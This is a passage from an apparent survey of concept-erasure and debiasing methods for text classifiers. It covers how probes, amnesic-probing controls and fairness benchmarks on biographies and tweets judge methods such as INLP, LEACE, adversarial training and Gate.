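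Debiasing had hardly changed the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A CV classifier that learned to favour men could use such associations even if a CV contained no explicitly gendered words.

This result does not count against LEACE, because neither of these methods makes the two groups' average vectors equal. Part of the result may reflect the words' meanings rather than gender. The words that leaned most towards "she" included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those most towards "he" included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about clothing and sport would probably form separate clusters anyway.

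### What later probes found

Later tests showed that nonlinear probes can still identify gender in biographies almost perfectly after linear erasure with LEACE. Nonlinear erasure has improved, however. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* tests LEOPARD on word vectors with gender labels much like Gonen and Goldberg's. LEOPARD reduced a nonlinear probe's accuracy from 100% to 51.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

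Even when probe accuracy is near chance, the ranking of methods depends on the measure of leakage. Minimum description length, an alternative to accuracy, is the number of bits needed to transmit the concept labels to someone who already has the vectors. It is low when a probe can learn the concept easily. For the biographies, it was 2.7 kilobits before erasure, 193.5 after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions and 236.9 after FaRM. By this measure FaRM hid gender better than LEOPARD, although the probe was more accurate after FaRM.

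The concept can also still leak within individual task classes (conditional leakage). *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) selected its settings by overall linear leakage, then trained separate probes within each task class. Low overall leakage did not generally mean low leakage within the classes.

### How a probe can find the wrong feature

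Methods such as INLP delete the features that a probe uses to predict the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the probe may also use features of the task, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest points. In the invented example below, the first number in each vector encodes only gender (positive for women), and the second encodes only profession (positive for surgeons).

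| | Original | INLP, one round | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Female nurse | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Male nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Male surgeon | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |

A probe that used only the first number would classify everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. The two people nearest its boundary, the female surgeon and the male nurse, also differ in profession, so adding the two numbers separates women from men with a larger margin of √2, about 1.41. A maximum-margin probe therefore gives gender and profession equal weight.

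INLP then deletes this mixed direction. The female surgeon and the male nurse become identical, so their professions can no longer be distinguished, while the other two people still differ by gender. The second number, which used to depend only on profession, now equals (profession − gender)/2. Suppose a profession classifier uses only this number, and a woman and a man both have an original value of 0.5, with first numbers of 1 and −1. Their new values are −0.25 and 0.75, so the classifier, which gave them the same label before the erasure, now labels the woman a nurse and the man a surgeon.

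Mean projection avoids the problem here because the women and men have the same average profession score. If most of the surgeons were men, the average profession scores would differ too, and mean projection would also mix gender and profession.

Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for adversarial training. The adversary can have exactly the same accuracy whether the encoder keeps some gender information or none. If that information also widens the profession classifier's margin, training may result in the encoder that keeps it.

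### Erasing a concept that the classifier never used

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier only on texts with the same value of the concept. The concept could not help the classifier predict labels in training, so they knew that erasing the concept should change nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on three tasks, varying how often the concept agreed with the task label in the data given to INLP. The first task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of words like "nobody" and "never" as the concept. The other two used tweets, with gender and race as the concepts. Whenever concept and label were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing and the tweet classifiers to less than 60% accuracy. These experiments kept the last layer fixed, whereas users of INLP normally retrain it.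 The results therefore measure damage to an existing classifier rather than what a new one could still learn.

Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to erase was sentence length. When the concept and label agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy first dropped after about seven projections, when a user might stop. At that point, changing only the length of a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before any erasure.

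Most real tasks have no simple way of changing the concept in a text, so Kumar and colleagues also propose a spuriousness score. It uses only texts that go against the correlation, such as happy tweets in the dialect that is mostly sad in the training data:

spuriousness = | 1 − (accuracy of the classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier) |

If a clean classifier gets 80% of these texts right and the classifier after erasure gets 60% right, the score is 0.25. By this measure, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words but did not end it. On the two sets of tweets, it was not significantly better than ordinary training. It also made a clean contradiction classifier start to use the concept.

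The proofs assume that concept and task features occupy separate parts of a fixed representation. This is rarely true of a real encoder, but the experiments do not depend on the assumption. CausaLM's control concepts are meant to address the same risk.

### Amnesic probing and random directions

Accuracy may drop after erasure because the model needed the concept or because the erasure damaged the representation in general. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, designed two controls to distinguish between these explanations. They used INLP to erase grammatical properties from BERT's final vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words.

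The first control deletes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much harm as erasing the property, there is no evidence that BERT used the property. The second control gives the correct property labels back to the model and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the damage. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any erasure:

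| Erased property | Directions deleted (of 768) | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random deletion | Accuracy with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity type | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
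| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result, because erasing it did far more harm than random deletion and restoring the labels repaired the damage. For grammatical relations, random deletion was almost as harmful as erasure, and the labels did not repair all of the damage. INLP had deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, so little else could have survived. (Restored accuracy can exceed 94% because labels and retraining also improve an undamaged model by three to four points.)

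A model may contain a concept without using it, as with the start and end of phrases. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer, but erasing that information did not hurt word prediction. Leakage of gender from a classifier's representations therefore shows only that the classifier could use gender.

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from BERT's earlier layers and tested whether later layers recovered them. When they erased coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on the following layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the erasure. The later layers could apparently rebuild the property from information that linear erasure had missed. Anyone who erases a concept inside an encoder therefore needs to test for it at the encoder's output.

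Kumar and colleagues object that amnesic probing can produce false alarms, since INLP damaged their clean classifiers too. Comparing INLP with random deletion may not catch these false alarms. If INLP deletes a task feature that correlates with the concept, it will do more harm than random deletion even if the classifier never used the concept. This may also have contributed to INLP's overestimates on CausaLM's template sentences.

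Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with two more precise methods. Each cell gives word accuracy after erasure, then after deleting the same number of random directions:

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
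| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP failed the control for two of the three properties. One was fine part of speech, for which it had passed in the original study. This time it deleted 765 dimensions instead of 585, leaving only three, which can't hold much information. Mean projection and LEACE deleted at most 45 directions and passed every time. With the labels restored, accuracy after these two methods was between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties, but after INLP it was 87.1% for grammatical relations.

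This control is easier to pass for a method that deletes few directions, because deleting 45 random directions out of 768 removes little information of any kind. A stricter control would delete directions that account for as much variation in the vectors as the erased ones do, or would erase an unrelated concept.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both failures on one scale. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target concept as intended, and selectivity is how well it leaves other concepts alone. The researchers tested BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model must choose between "locks" and "lock". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the control was the same property of the other noun ("keys").

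Separate validation probes supplied the measurements. They learned from different texts than the probes used for erasure, with the two nouns' numbers made independent so that neither could serve as a clue to the other. After perfect erasure, a validation probe should consider singular and plural equally likely. If it gives "singular" a probability of p,

completeness = 1 − 2 · | p − 0.5 |

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. Selectivity is 1 minus the shift in the probe's probabilities for the other noun, as a share of the largest possible shift. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. These are the results for BERT's last layer at each method's most reliable setting:

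| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP and RLACE erase the concept, while AlterRep and FGSM change it to the opposite value. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves each vector across their boundaries instead of onto them. Stronger settings generally made an intervention more complete but less selective. No method was reliable in every layer.

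The erasure methods' low completeness scores may overstate how much of the concept remains. The validation probes learned only from ordinary vectors. Canby and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low scores, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The measure also depends on a probe's confidence, whether or not its answers are correct. A probe that gave "singular" a probability of 90% for every erased vector would produce a completeness of only 0.2, although its answers would contain no information about the subject. Training a new probe on the erased vectors, as Elazar and Goldberg did, is a better test of whether the concept is gone.

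*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to larger models, including Llama-3-8B, but only for methods that change a concept's value.

Other researchers measure changes to the whole representation. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes a method that predicts the concept, then transforms each group separately so that both end up with the same distribution. In a test on word vectors, the correlation between word-pair similarity and human ratings was 0.70 before erasure, 0.71 after MUtE, 0.53 after FaRM and 0.33 after KRaM. Yet MUtE preserved only 19% of each word's nearest neighbours, compared with 13% for FaRM and 10% for KRaM. A representation can therefore pass one test of preservation even though much of its local structure has changed. Baseline results also vary between papers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reported a correlation of 0.58 for KRaM on the same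 benchmark.

### What a guarantee can settle

One reply to these criticisms is that anyone can check a precise guarantee. For LEACE, this only requires comparing the group averages. If a nonlinear probe can still recover the concept afterwards, the guarantee still holds, but the user needed a stronger one.

Simai and colleagues offer such a guarantee for nonlinear probes. Their encoder turns x into an erased vector z, and a decoder is trained to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for statistical dependence between z and c. If the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of c, no probe can recover the concept from z, and z retains everything else. Real training only approaches these conditions, but the rebuilding error measures the first, and probes and statistical tests on new data measure the second.

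The proof also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of the concept. This assumption fails when gender correlates with profession, so part of the damage that Kumar and colleagues observed comes from trying to erase the concept at all, and a better probe would not prevent it.

Equalising the averages within each diagnosis instead of overall can avoid much of this loss. When He and colleagues changed LEACE to do this, a linear classifier lost 76% less of its diagnostic performance, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed about the same. If the goal is equal opportunity, most of what standard LEACE removed in that experiment was useful information, and removing it brought no benefit. Neither version stopped nonlinear probes.

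Researchers can also measure damage to other concepts, but only those they choose in advance. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues argue that the random-deletion and restored-label controls should be standard in amnesic probing.

### Checks to look for in an erasure paper

- New probes, trained after the erasure and tested on texts that played no part in it. They should include nonlinear probes of several kinds and sizes, with the accuracy of a constant guess next to each result.
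- Leakage among texts with the same task label, or on data in which the label gives no clue to the concept.
- A probe at the point where the classifier reads the representation, if the erasure happened in an earlier layer.
- A control that deletes equally many random directions, and the number of directions deleted.
- Accuracy on named control concepts before and after erasure, especially concepts that correlate with the erased one.
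- A trial on a classifier that never used the concept, whose predictions should stay the same.
- Results over several random seeds, with baselines tuned as carefully as the new method.

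## Benchmark comparisons: does less leakage mean fairer predictions?

Probes and controls show how much of a concept an erasure removed, but an employer needs to know whether the predictions became fairer. Shen and colleagues measured both leakage and the TPR gap for eight training methods on the tweets (Moji) and the biographies (Bias in Bios), and found that leakage was a poor predictor of the gap. Many researchers studying erasure measured only one of the two and assumed that the other would follow.

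### Eight training methods, two datasets

In each classifier, a frozen encoder (DeepMoji for the tweets, BERT for the biographies) turned the text into a vector. A small network with two layers of 300 units transformed this vector, and a last layer predicted the label from the result. Shen and colleagues measured leakage on the transformed vector with a nonlinear probe. Their fairness score is 100 minus the RMS TPR gap in percentage points. They averaged all results over five runs.

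Besides a plain classifier, INLP and adversarial training, they tested two methods of their own, Con-dp and Con-eo. These use a contrastive loss, which is low when the vectors of chosen partner texts lie close together compared with the vectors of other texts. Con-dp minimises

L = L_task + α · L_same label − β · L_same group

The second term pulls texts with the same label together. The third has a minus sign, so it penalises representations that place texts from the same group closer to each other than to texts from other groups. Con-eo makes the group comparison separately within each class. Gate, also in the table, instead gives the classifier the protected attribute as an input.

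| Method | Moji: accuracy | Fairness | Leakage | Bios: accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Gate | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Con-dp | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |

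INLP and adversarial training made predictions fairer. On the tweets, INLP cut the gap from 38.8 to 14.4 points and adversarial training cut it to 9.6. Accuracy also rose, because dialect is a misleading clue in the balanced test tweets. But INLP lowered leakage by only 1.2 points, while Con-dp brought leakage almost down to chance and still left a slightly larger gap than adversarial training. On the biographies, Con-dp had the lowest leakage of all eight methods and the largest gap, although the difference from the plain classifier (15.7 against 14.9 points) is within the variation between runs. Gate leaked the attribute completely and was among the fairest methods on both datasets.

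In the biographies, someone who knew only each person's profession could guess their gender correctly about 63% of the time, based on the counts that Shen and colleagues publish for the training data. A leakage of 50% would therefore not be a sensible target. Con-dp's leakage of 76.3% is well above 63%, so its representation still contains gender information beyond the profession. The choice of probe made little difference. For the plain classifier on the tweets, eight nonlinear probes gave leakages between 87.0% and 87.9%, and a linear probe gave 84.8%.

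### How much the correlation can support

Shen and colleagues also computed the correlation between low leakage and high fairness, where 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly. The correlation was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies, and they concluded that there is little or no linear relationship.

These figures are based on only 40 real runs, five for each of eight methods. Shen and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to each method's runs, sorted the methods into five families, and drew 20,000 random points from each family. The resulting 100,000 simulated points add no information to the original runs. Runs of the same method also resemble each other, so the correlation depends mainly on the eight methods' averages. Shen and colleagues report no confidence interval for it.

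The correlation computed directly from the published averages, with each family weighted equally, is about 0.06 for the tweets and −0.50 for the biographies. Leaving out Gate raises the correlation for the tweets to about 0.34. Leaving out Con-dp and Con-eo changes the correlation for the biographies to about +0.21, so even the sign depends on which methods are compared.

Shen and colleagues also chose each method's settings by accuracy and fairness on validation data, not by leakage. Their results show that someone choosing between tuned methods cannot infer the gap from the leakage, but reducing leakage within one method might still affect the gap.

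### Balanced training and Gate

The fair results with high leakage came from methods that change what the classifier learns from each group. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) starts from the fact that ordinary training minimises the average loss over all texts, so a group with few examples in a class has little influence on how the classifier treats that class. For example, only 1,308 of the 8,829 surgeons in the training biographies are women.

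Reweighting multiplies the loss of each text with label y and group g by

weight(y, g) = n_y / (2 · n_{y,g})

where n_y is the number of texts with label y, n_{y,g} is the number of those that belong to group g, and 2 is the number of groups. A female surgeon gets a weight of 3.38 and a male surgeon 0.59. Women and men then contribute equally to the loss for surgeons, while surgeons as a whole count as much as before.

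This targets the TPR gap because the cross-entropy loss within a class, which is the average of −log(probability of the correct label), is a smooth substitute for the true positive rate, which training cannot optimise directly. With equal weights, the loss on female surgeons counts as much as the loss on male surgeons.

Discarding texts until the groups are balanced has the same purpose. On the biographies, Han and colleagues kept equal numbers of women and men in every profession and left the professions' relative sizes unchanged. This reduced the training set from 257,000 to 37,000 biographies, because every profession had to shrink in the same proportion as dietitians, only 183 of whom were men. The gap fell from 16.0 to 9.7 points and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.4%. Reweighting the full dataset instead gave a larger gap, 13.9 points, and a lower accuracy, 75.7%. Equalising only the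 total numbers of women and men left the gap at 15.6 points, because those totals were already similar and gender was still correlated with profession.

Gate adds the protected attribute to the classifier. One network E processes every text, a further network for each group processes only that group's texts, and the last layer c reads both outputs:

ŷ = c( E(x), E_g(x) )

Without balanced training, Gate made the bias far worse. The gap rose from 31.0 to 65.2 points and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 64.8%, because a network that receives the dialect learns to use its correlation with sentiment in the skewed training tweets. With balanced training, dialect no longer predicts sentiment, but it can still help the classifier interpret words that the two groups use differently. The gap fell to 13.8 points, compared with 21.5 for balanced training without Gate, and accuracy rose to 74.9%. A larger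 ordinary network with balanced training still had a gap of 20.9 points, so the improvement did not come from Gate's additional parameters. Shen and colleagues' results for Gate also include balanced training.

A practical drawback of Gate is that it needs the protected attribute of every new person. An employer would have to ask applicants for their gender and let the classifier use the answer. Many people would object to that even if women and men had equal true positive rates. The TPR gap also does not measure how often a different answer would change the prediction. Han and colleagues suggest averaging the group networks when the attribute is unknown. They also tuned the mixture for each group, which reduced the gap on the tweets to 7.1 points without balanced training. The best mixture gave the opposite dialect's network 64% of the weight for one group and 99% for the other, so it largely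 swapped the two networks, and it still required each author's dialect.

Two more methods in Shen and colleagues' comparison act on the predictions or losses instead of the representation. FairBatch adjusts how often training draws examples from each group, and EO-GLB changes the weights of examples when the groups' losses differ. FairBatch scored 90.6 for fairness on the tweets and 89.5 on the biographies, while EO-GLB scored 90.1 and 88.4. Their leakage stayed within about two points of the plain classifier's.

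The rankings depend partly on tuning. When Han and colleagues ran INLP on the tweets, the gap rose slightly, from 31.0 to 33.8 points, whereas Shen and colleagues found that INLP more than halved it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that INLP and adversarial training do better when tuned more extensively than in their experiments.

### Why a gap can close while a probe still succeeds

A classifier may ignore information that a probe can find. With two classes and a linear last layer, the prediction depends on a single number:

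score = w · h(x) + b

If h(x) has 300 dimensions, information in the 299 directions perpendicular to w has no effect on the prediction. With 28 professions, at most 27 directions affect the prediction. A probe learns its own weights, so it can use information in all 300.

Suppose each tweet has the vector (s, d), where s measures how happy the words are and d is 1 for one dialect and −1 for the other. A classifier trained on skewed data might classify a tweet as happy if s + 2d is positive. Training on balanced data could change the rule to "s is positive" without changing any vector. A probe could still predict the dialect from d with perfect accuracy, but the classifier would no longer use d. If s is equally reliable in both dialects, the TPR gap disappears.

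Information in a direction the classifier does use can also be harmless if it is too weak to change a decision. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) point out that two groups' vectors could differ only in their least significant digits. A probe could then separate the groups perfectly even though both received identical recommendations.

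Their experiments compare how well a classifier can predict a user's gender or age from a recommender system's representation with how well it can predict them from the 40 items recommended. They measure both by AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing. The main dataset, MovieLens, has about 6,000 users and 3,500 films. As training reduced that information in the representation, the AUROC for the recommendations approached 0.5 while the AUROC for the representation was still about 0.6. Further erasure would probably have made the recommendations less accurate without making them more similar between groups.

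Vassøy and colleagues also found that methods with the same leakage could differ in how much their recommendations varied between groups. For a given leakage, one of two methods gave more similar recommendations across groups on MovieLens, while the other did so on artificial data in which the groups' tastes differed less. Leakage is therefore a poor measure for comparing methods, as Shen and colleagues had argued for text classifiers.

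But methods trained to reduce leakage of gender and age did give women and men, or older and younger users, more similar recommendations than the ordinary system did. In a system without fairness training, as the groups' tastes moved further apart, differences between their recommendations rose almost in proportion to leakage. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that leakage is at best an upper limit on the influence of demographics.

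The study measured something closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity, so it does not directly show whether less leakage narrows TPR gaps. Its AUROC of 0.5 also does not prove that the information was removed, because another probe might still find it. In some tests, neural networks missed group differences in the recommendations that were visible in a simple count of each item's audience.

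### Why a gap can remain when leakage falls

On the biographies, Con-dp had much lower leakage but no smaller gap. One possible reason is that Con-dp is designed for overall independence, which does not guarantee equal opportunity when women and men hold a profession at different rates. Shen and colleagues suspect instead that contrastive losses work poorly with many classes. They repeated the comparison with two, four, six and eight professions. Con-dp was competitive with the other methods when the only professions were nurse and surgeon, but with eight professions both contrastive methods had the worst balance of accuracy and fairness.

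The test with two professions also makes base rates less likely as the main explanation. Con-dp did well there even though women are 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons. Con-eo is designed to produce independence within each class, which should have avoided the problem of base rates, but it barely reduced the gap on the full dataset, with a fairness of 85.2. Its leakage was still 84.9%, so it probably did not come close to that independence.

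The two measures also weight professions differently. Leakage is an average over all biographies, nearly a third of which describe professors, whereas the RMS gap gives every profession equal weight. A method could greatly reduce leakage among professors and physicians without affecting the small professions that contribute most to the RMS gap.

### More pressure on one method

A comparison between methods leaves open what happens when one method erases more strongly. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, ran this experiment with a method called Wasserstein Fair Classification (WFC). They first train a helper network to predict gender. They then train the task network so that its hidden vector Z_y is as independent as possible of the helper's hidden vector Z_a:

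loss = L_task + β · W₁( p(Z_y, Z_a), p(Z_y) · p(Z_a) )

Here p(Z_y, Z_a) is the distribution of vector pairs from the same text, and p(Z_y) · p(Z_a) is the distribution of randomly matched pairs. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to produce the other. It is zero if the vectors are independent. A larger β puts more weight on independence.

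| β | Bios: accuracy | Fairness | Leakage | Moji: accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 75.2 | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 91.8 | 71.4 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 86.1 | 70.1 | 92.7 | 82.5 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 94.7 | 83.0 |

On the biographies, increasing β from 1 to 100 reduced leakage by 19 points, but the gap grew by about a point. On the tweets, the gap shrank by 3.3 points while accuracy fell by 7.3 points, and leakage stopped falling after β = 5. These comparisons are better evidence than the correlation between methods, because only the strength of the erasure changes.

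At β = 1, WFC had already reduced the gap on the tweets from 38.8 to 8.6 points with hardly any change in leakage. The Wasserstein distance may explain this. If the two groups' vectors differ by a tiny but consistent amount, a probe can tell them apart, but the penalty is small because one group's vectors would have to move very little to match the other's. Larger differences, which are more likely to affect predictions, incur a larger penalty.

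Applying the penalty to the output scores instead of the last hidden layer lowered leakage on the tweets from 86.9% to 64.5%, but also lowered fairness from 91.4 to 70.2. Replacing the helper's hidden vector with its final prediction of dialect also lowered both, to 81.0% leakage and 65.0 fairness.

Leteno and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer encoder built on the language model Mistral-7B. On the biographies, the plain classifier had an accuracy of 85.5%, a fairness score of 86.1 and leakage of 97.9%. Gate with balanced training was the fairest method, scoring 92.7, although its leakage was 99.9% and its accuracy 84.4%. Adversarial training with balanced data had a fairness score of 91.4 and leakage of 86.2%. WFC had a fairness score of 90.0 and almost the same leakage as the plain classifier. Its accuracy was 85.2%, the smallest drop among the methods that improved fairness.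 Gate without balanced training was again less fair than the plain classifier, scoring 83.5.

In the older comparison, Gate and adversarial training did better than WFC on both datasets by Leteno and colleagues' combined score. Leteno and colleagues say that WFC had the best balance of accuracy and fairness among methods without fine-tuning. That ranking needs correcting because they describe most of Shen and colleagues' results as coming from a fine-tuned BERT, when Shen and colleagues kept their encoders frozen.

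### Methods without attribute labels

WFC needs few gender labels for the biographies. A helper trained on 1% of these labels identified gender with 99% accuracy. Leteno and colleagues also trained helpers on other texts, either 8,640 template sentences or 2,700 computer-generated descriptions of people. Fairness on the biographies was 88.9 with either of these helpers, compared with 89.0 with the helper trained on biographies.

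The transfer was less reliable when they deleted gendered words from the generated descriptions. The helper's accuracy on biographies fell to 75.3% on average and varied widely between runs, and the final classifier's fairness fell to 86.8. They then trained the helper to give similar hidden vectors to both kinds of text, which raised its accuracy to 98.0% and the classifier's fairness to 88.7. An organisation could use gender labels from another dataset, provided that the texts in that dataset indicate gender in a similar way to its own.

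*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) uses no attribute labels. At each layer of the encoder, a small detector predicts whether the main classifier will get a text right, without seeing the text's label. If the detector is confident, the main classifier may be relying on a simple shortcut. Adversarial training then makes the texts where the detector is confident, and the texts the main classifier gets wrong, hard to distinguish from the rest.

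With BERT, MABR reduced the TPR gap on the tweets from 24.3 to 13.7 points and accuracy from 77.1% to 76.6%. On the biographies, the gap fell from 13.5 to 10.1 points and accuracy from 86.9% to 85.7%. INLP, which used gender labels, left a gap of 13.1 points at the same accuracy. However, Yin and colleagues did not measure how well a probe could predict race or gender afterwards, so it is unclear whether the gaps shrank because the concept was harder to find. The detector may also have been confident because a text was easy to classify, which has nothing to do with bias.

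Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024) measured leakage but not the gap in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*. Their method pulls each text's vector towards the average vector of its class. The aim is for all surgeons, for example, to have nearly the same vector, which would then carry little information about gender. On biographies with explicit gender words already deleted, the method lowered a gender probe's balanced accuracy from 67.0% to 59.2% and profession accuracy from 84.3% to 84.0%. On a hate-speech dataset, it lowered a race probe's score from 93.3% to 66.7% and raised task accuracy from 80.0% to 81.7%.

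These large reductions in leakage do not establish that predictions became fairer. Even if the vectors around each class average reveal little about gender, new texts about female surgeons could still end up near the wrong average more often than texts about male surgeons. Masoudian and colleagues would need to report true positive rates for each group to rule this out.

### Levelling down

A gap can shrink because the better-served group does worse, as in the invented example of the surgeons. Philosophers call this levelling down, and the fairness score does not distinguish it from an improvement for the worse-served group. In the experiment with different values of β, Leteno and colleagues' procedure for balancing accuracy and fairness selected a tweet classifier with a fairness of 99.5 and an accuracy of 50.4%. This classifier was an early version of the network that had learned almost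 nothing, so its predictions were equally poor for each group.

Shen and colleagues' main results on the tweets are more encouraging. The four combinations of sentiment and dialect are equally common in the test data, so accuracy is the average of their four true positive rates. If the gap between dialects is the same size for happy and sad tweets, adversarial training raised the rate from about 53% to 71% for the two combinations the plain classifier recognised less well, and lowered it from about 92% to 80% for the other two. Part of the accuracy lost on those two had come from the tweets' dialect rather than their content.

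The biographies give a less favourable picture. Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the "do no harm" test, compared INLP with three other methods. One corrects for unequal opportunity, another trains separate classifiers for women and men, and the last trains on additional gender-swapped biographies. Zhu and colleagues report true positive rates for each gender as well as the RMS gap:

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap | TPR, women | TPR, men |
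|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 79.9 | 15.7 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| Equal-opportunity correction | 72.8 | 12.0 | 73.4 | 71.4 |
| Separate classifiers | 79.9 | 15.6 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 79.8 | 14.2 | 80.6 | 78.5 |
| INLP | 78.1 | 12.1 | 78.9 | 76.8 |

The two methods that reduced the gap most also reduced the true positive rate for both women and men. INLP narrowed the gap in 86% of the professions, but it lowered women's true positive rate in about half of them. Each of the four methods narrowed the gap without harming the worse-served group in at most half of the professions. Separate classifiers did comparatively well on this test mainly because they changed very little.

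INLP does not necessarily cause this harm. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the gap on the biographies from 14.9 to 11.4 points while accuracy stayed at 82.3%. Performance could still have fallen in some professions and risen in others, and Shen and colleagues do not report true positive rates by gender.

The gap can shrink even while results get worse for the group that was already behind. When Yin and colleagues used RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, INLP had the smallest gap on the tweets, at 8.8 points compared with 26.1 without debiasing and 12.6 with MABR. But accuracy fell from 77.9% to 64.7% with INLP and only to 76.3% with MABR. If the test tweets were balanced and the gap was the same for both sentiments, these figures imply that the true positive rate for the group that was behind fell from about 65% to 60% with INLP and rose to about 70% with MABR.

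## How much accuracy is lost

Erasing gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies has reduced the accuracy of profession classifiers by 0 to 25 percentage points. Four factors explain most of this range: how strongly the concept correlates with the label in the data used for erasure, how much leakage the user accepts, whether the method uses task labels, and how the encoder represents the texts before erasure.

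### Reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve shows how much accuracy is lost at each strength of erasure. The horizontal axis is leakage, measured by how accurately a probe predicts the concept, and the vertical axis is accuracy on the task. For the biographies, the curve starts on the right with the unaltered vectors, where accuracy is about 99% for gender and 80% for profession. Each further round of erasure adds a point to the left, and the curve ends where the probe does no better than always guessing the more common gender. Where the curve is flat, erasure doesn't reduce task accuracy. If it drops steeply near the left edge, most of the loss comes from removing the last traces of the concept. Methods that erase in a single step, such as LEACE, appear as single points.

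At equal leakage, the method with the higher task accuracy has lost less. But curves from different papers are hard to compare, because a weak probe underestimates leakage, which shifts every point to the left and makes the loss of accuracy look smaller. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti train three neural networks and seven support vector machines (another kind of nonlinear classifier) on each representation and plot the highest accuracy any of them reaches. After one erasure, their neural networks predicted the concept no better than chance, but a support vector machine still predicted it with about 80% accuracy. When they compressed the vectors, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

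The values on the vertical axis also depend on whether the concept still predicts the label in the test data. Neither axis measures bias, so readers also need the gaps between groups to interpret a curve.

### How Obliviator works

Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance detects only linear relationships. HSIC detects nonlinear ones too, by comparing the texts in pairs:

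HSIC = (1/n²) · trace( K H L H )

The matrix K contains the similarity between the vectors of each pair of texts, and L contains the similarity between their concept labels. H is a fixed matrix that subtracts the averages. HSIC is high if texts about people of the same gender tend to have more similar vectors than other pairs. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the vectors are independent of gender.

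If the two groups are the same size and L is 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise, HSIC is one eighth of the squared maximum mean discrepancy that LEOPARD uses. HSIC is therefore about 0.10 in the earlier example, where LEACE left the women at −1 and 1 and the men at −3 and 3, although the covariance with gender is zero. HSIC can also compare two sets of vectors, and Obliviator uses this comparison to measure how much of the original information survives.

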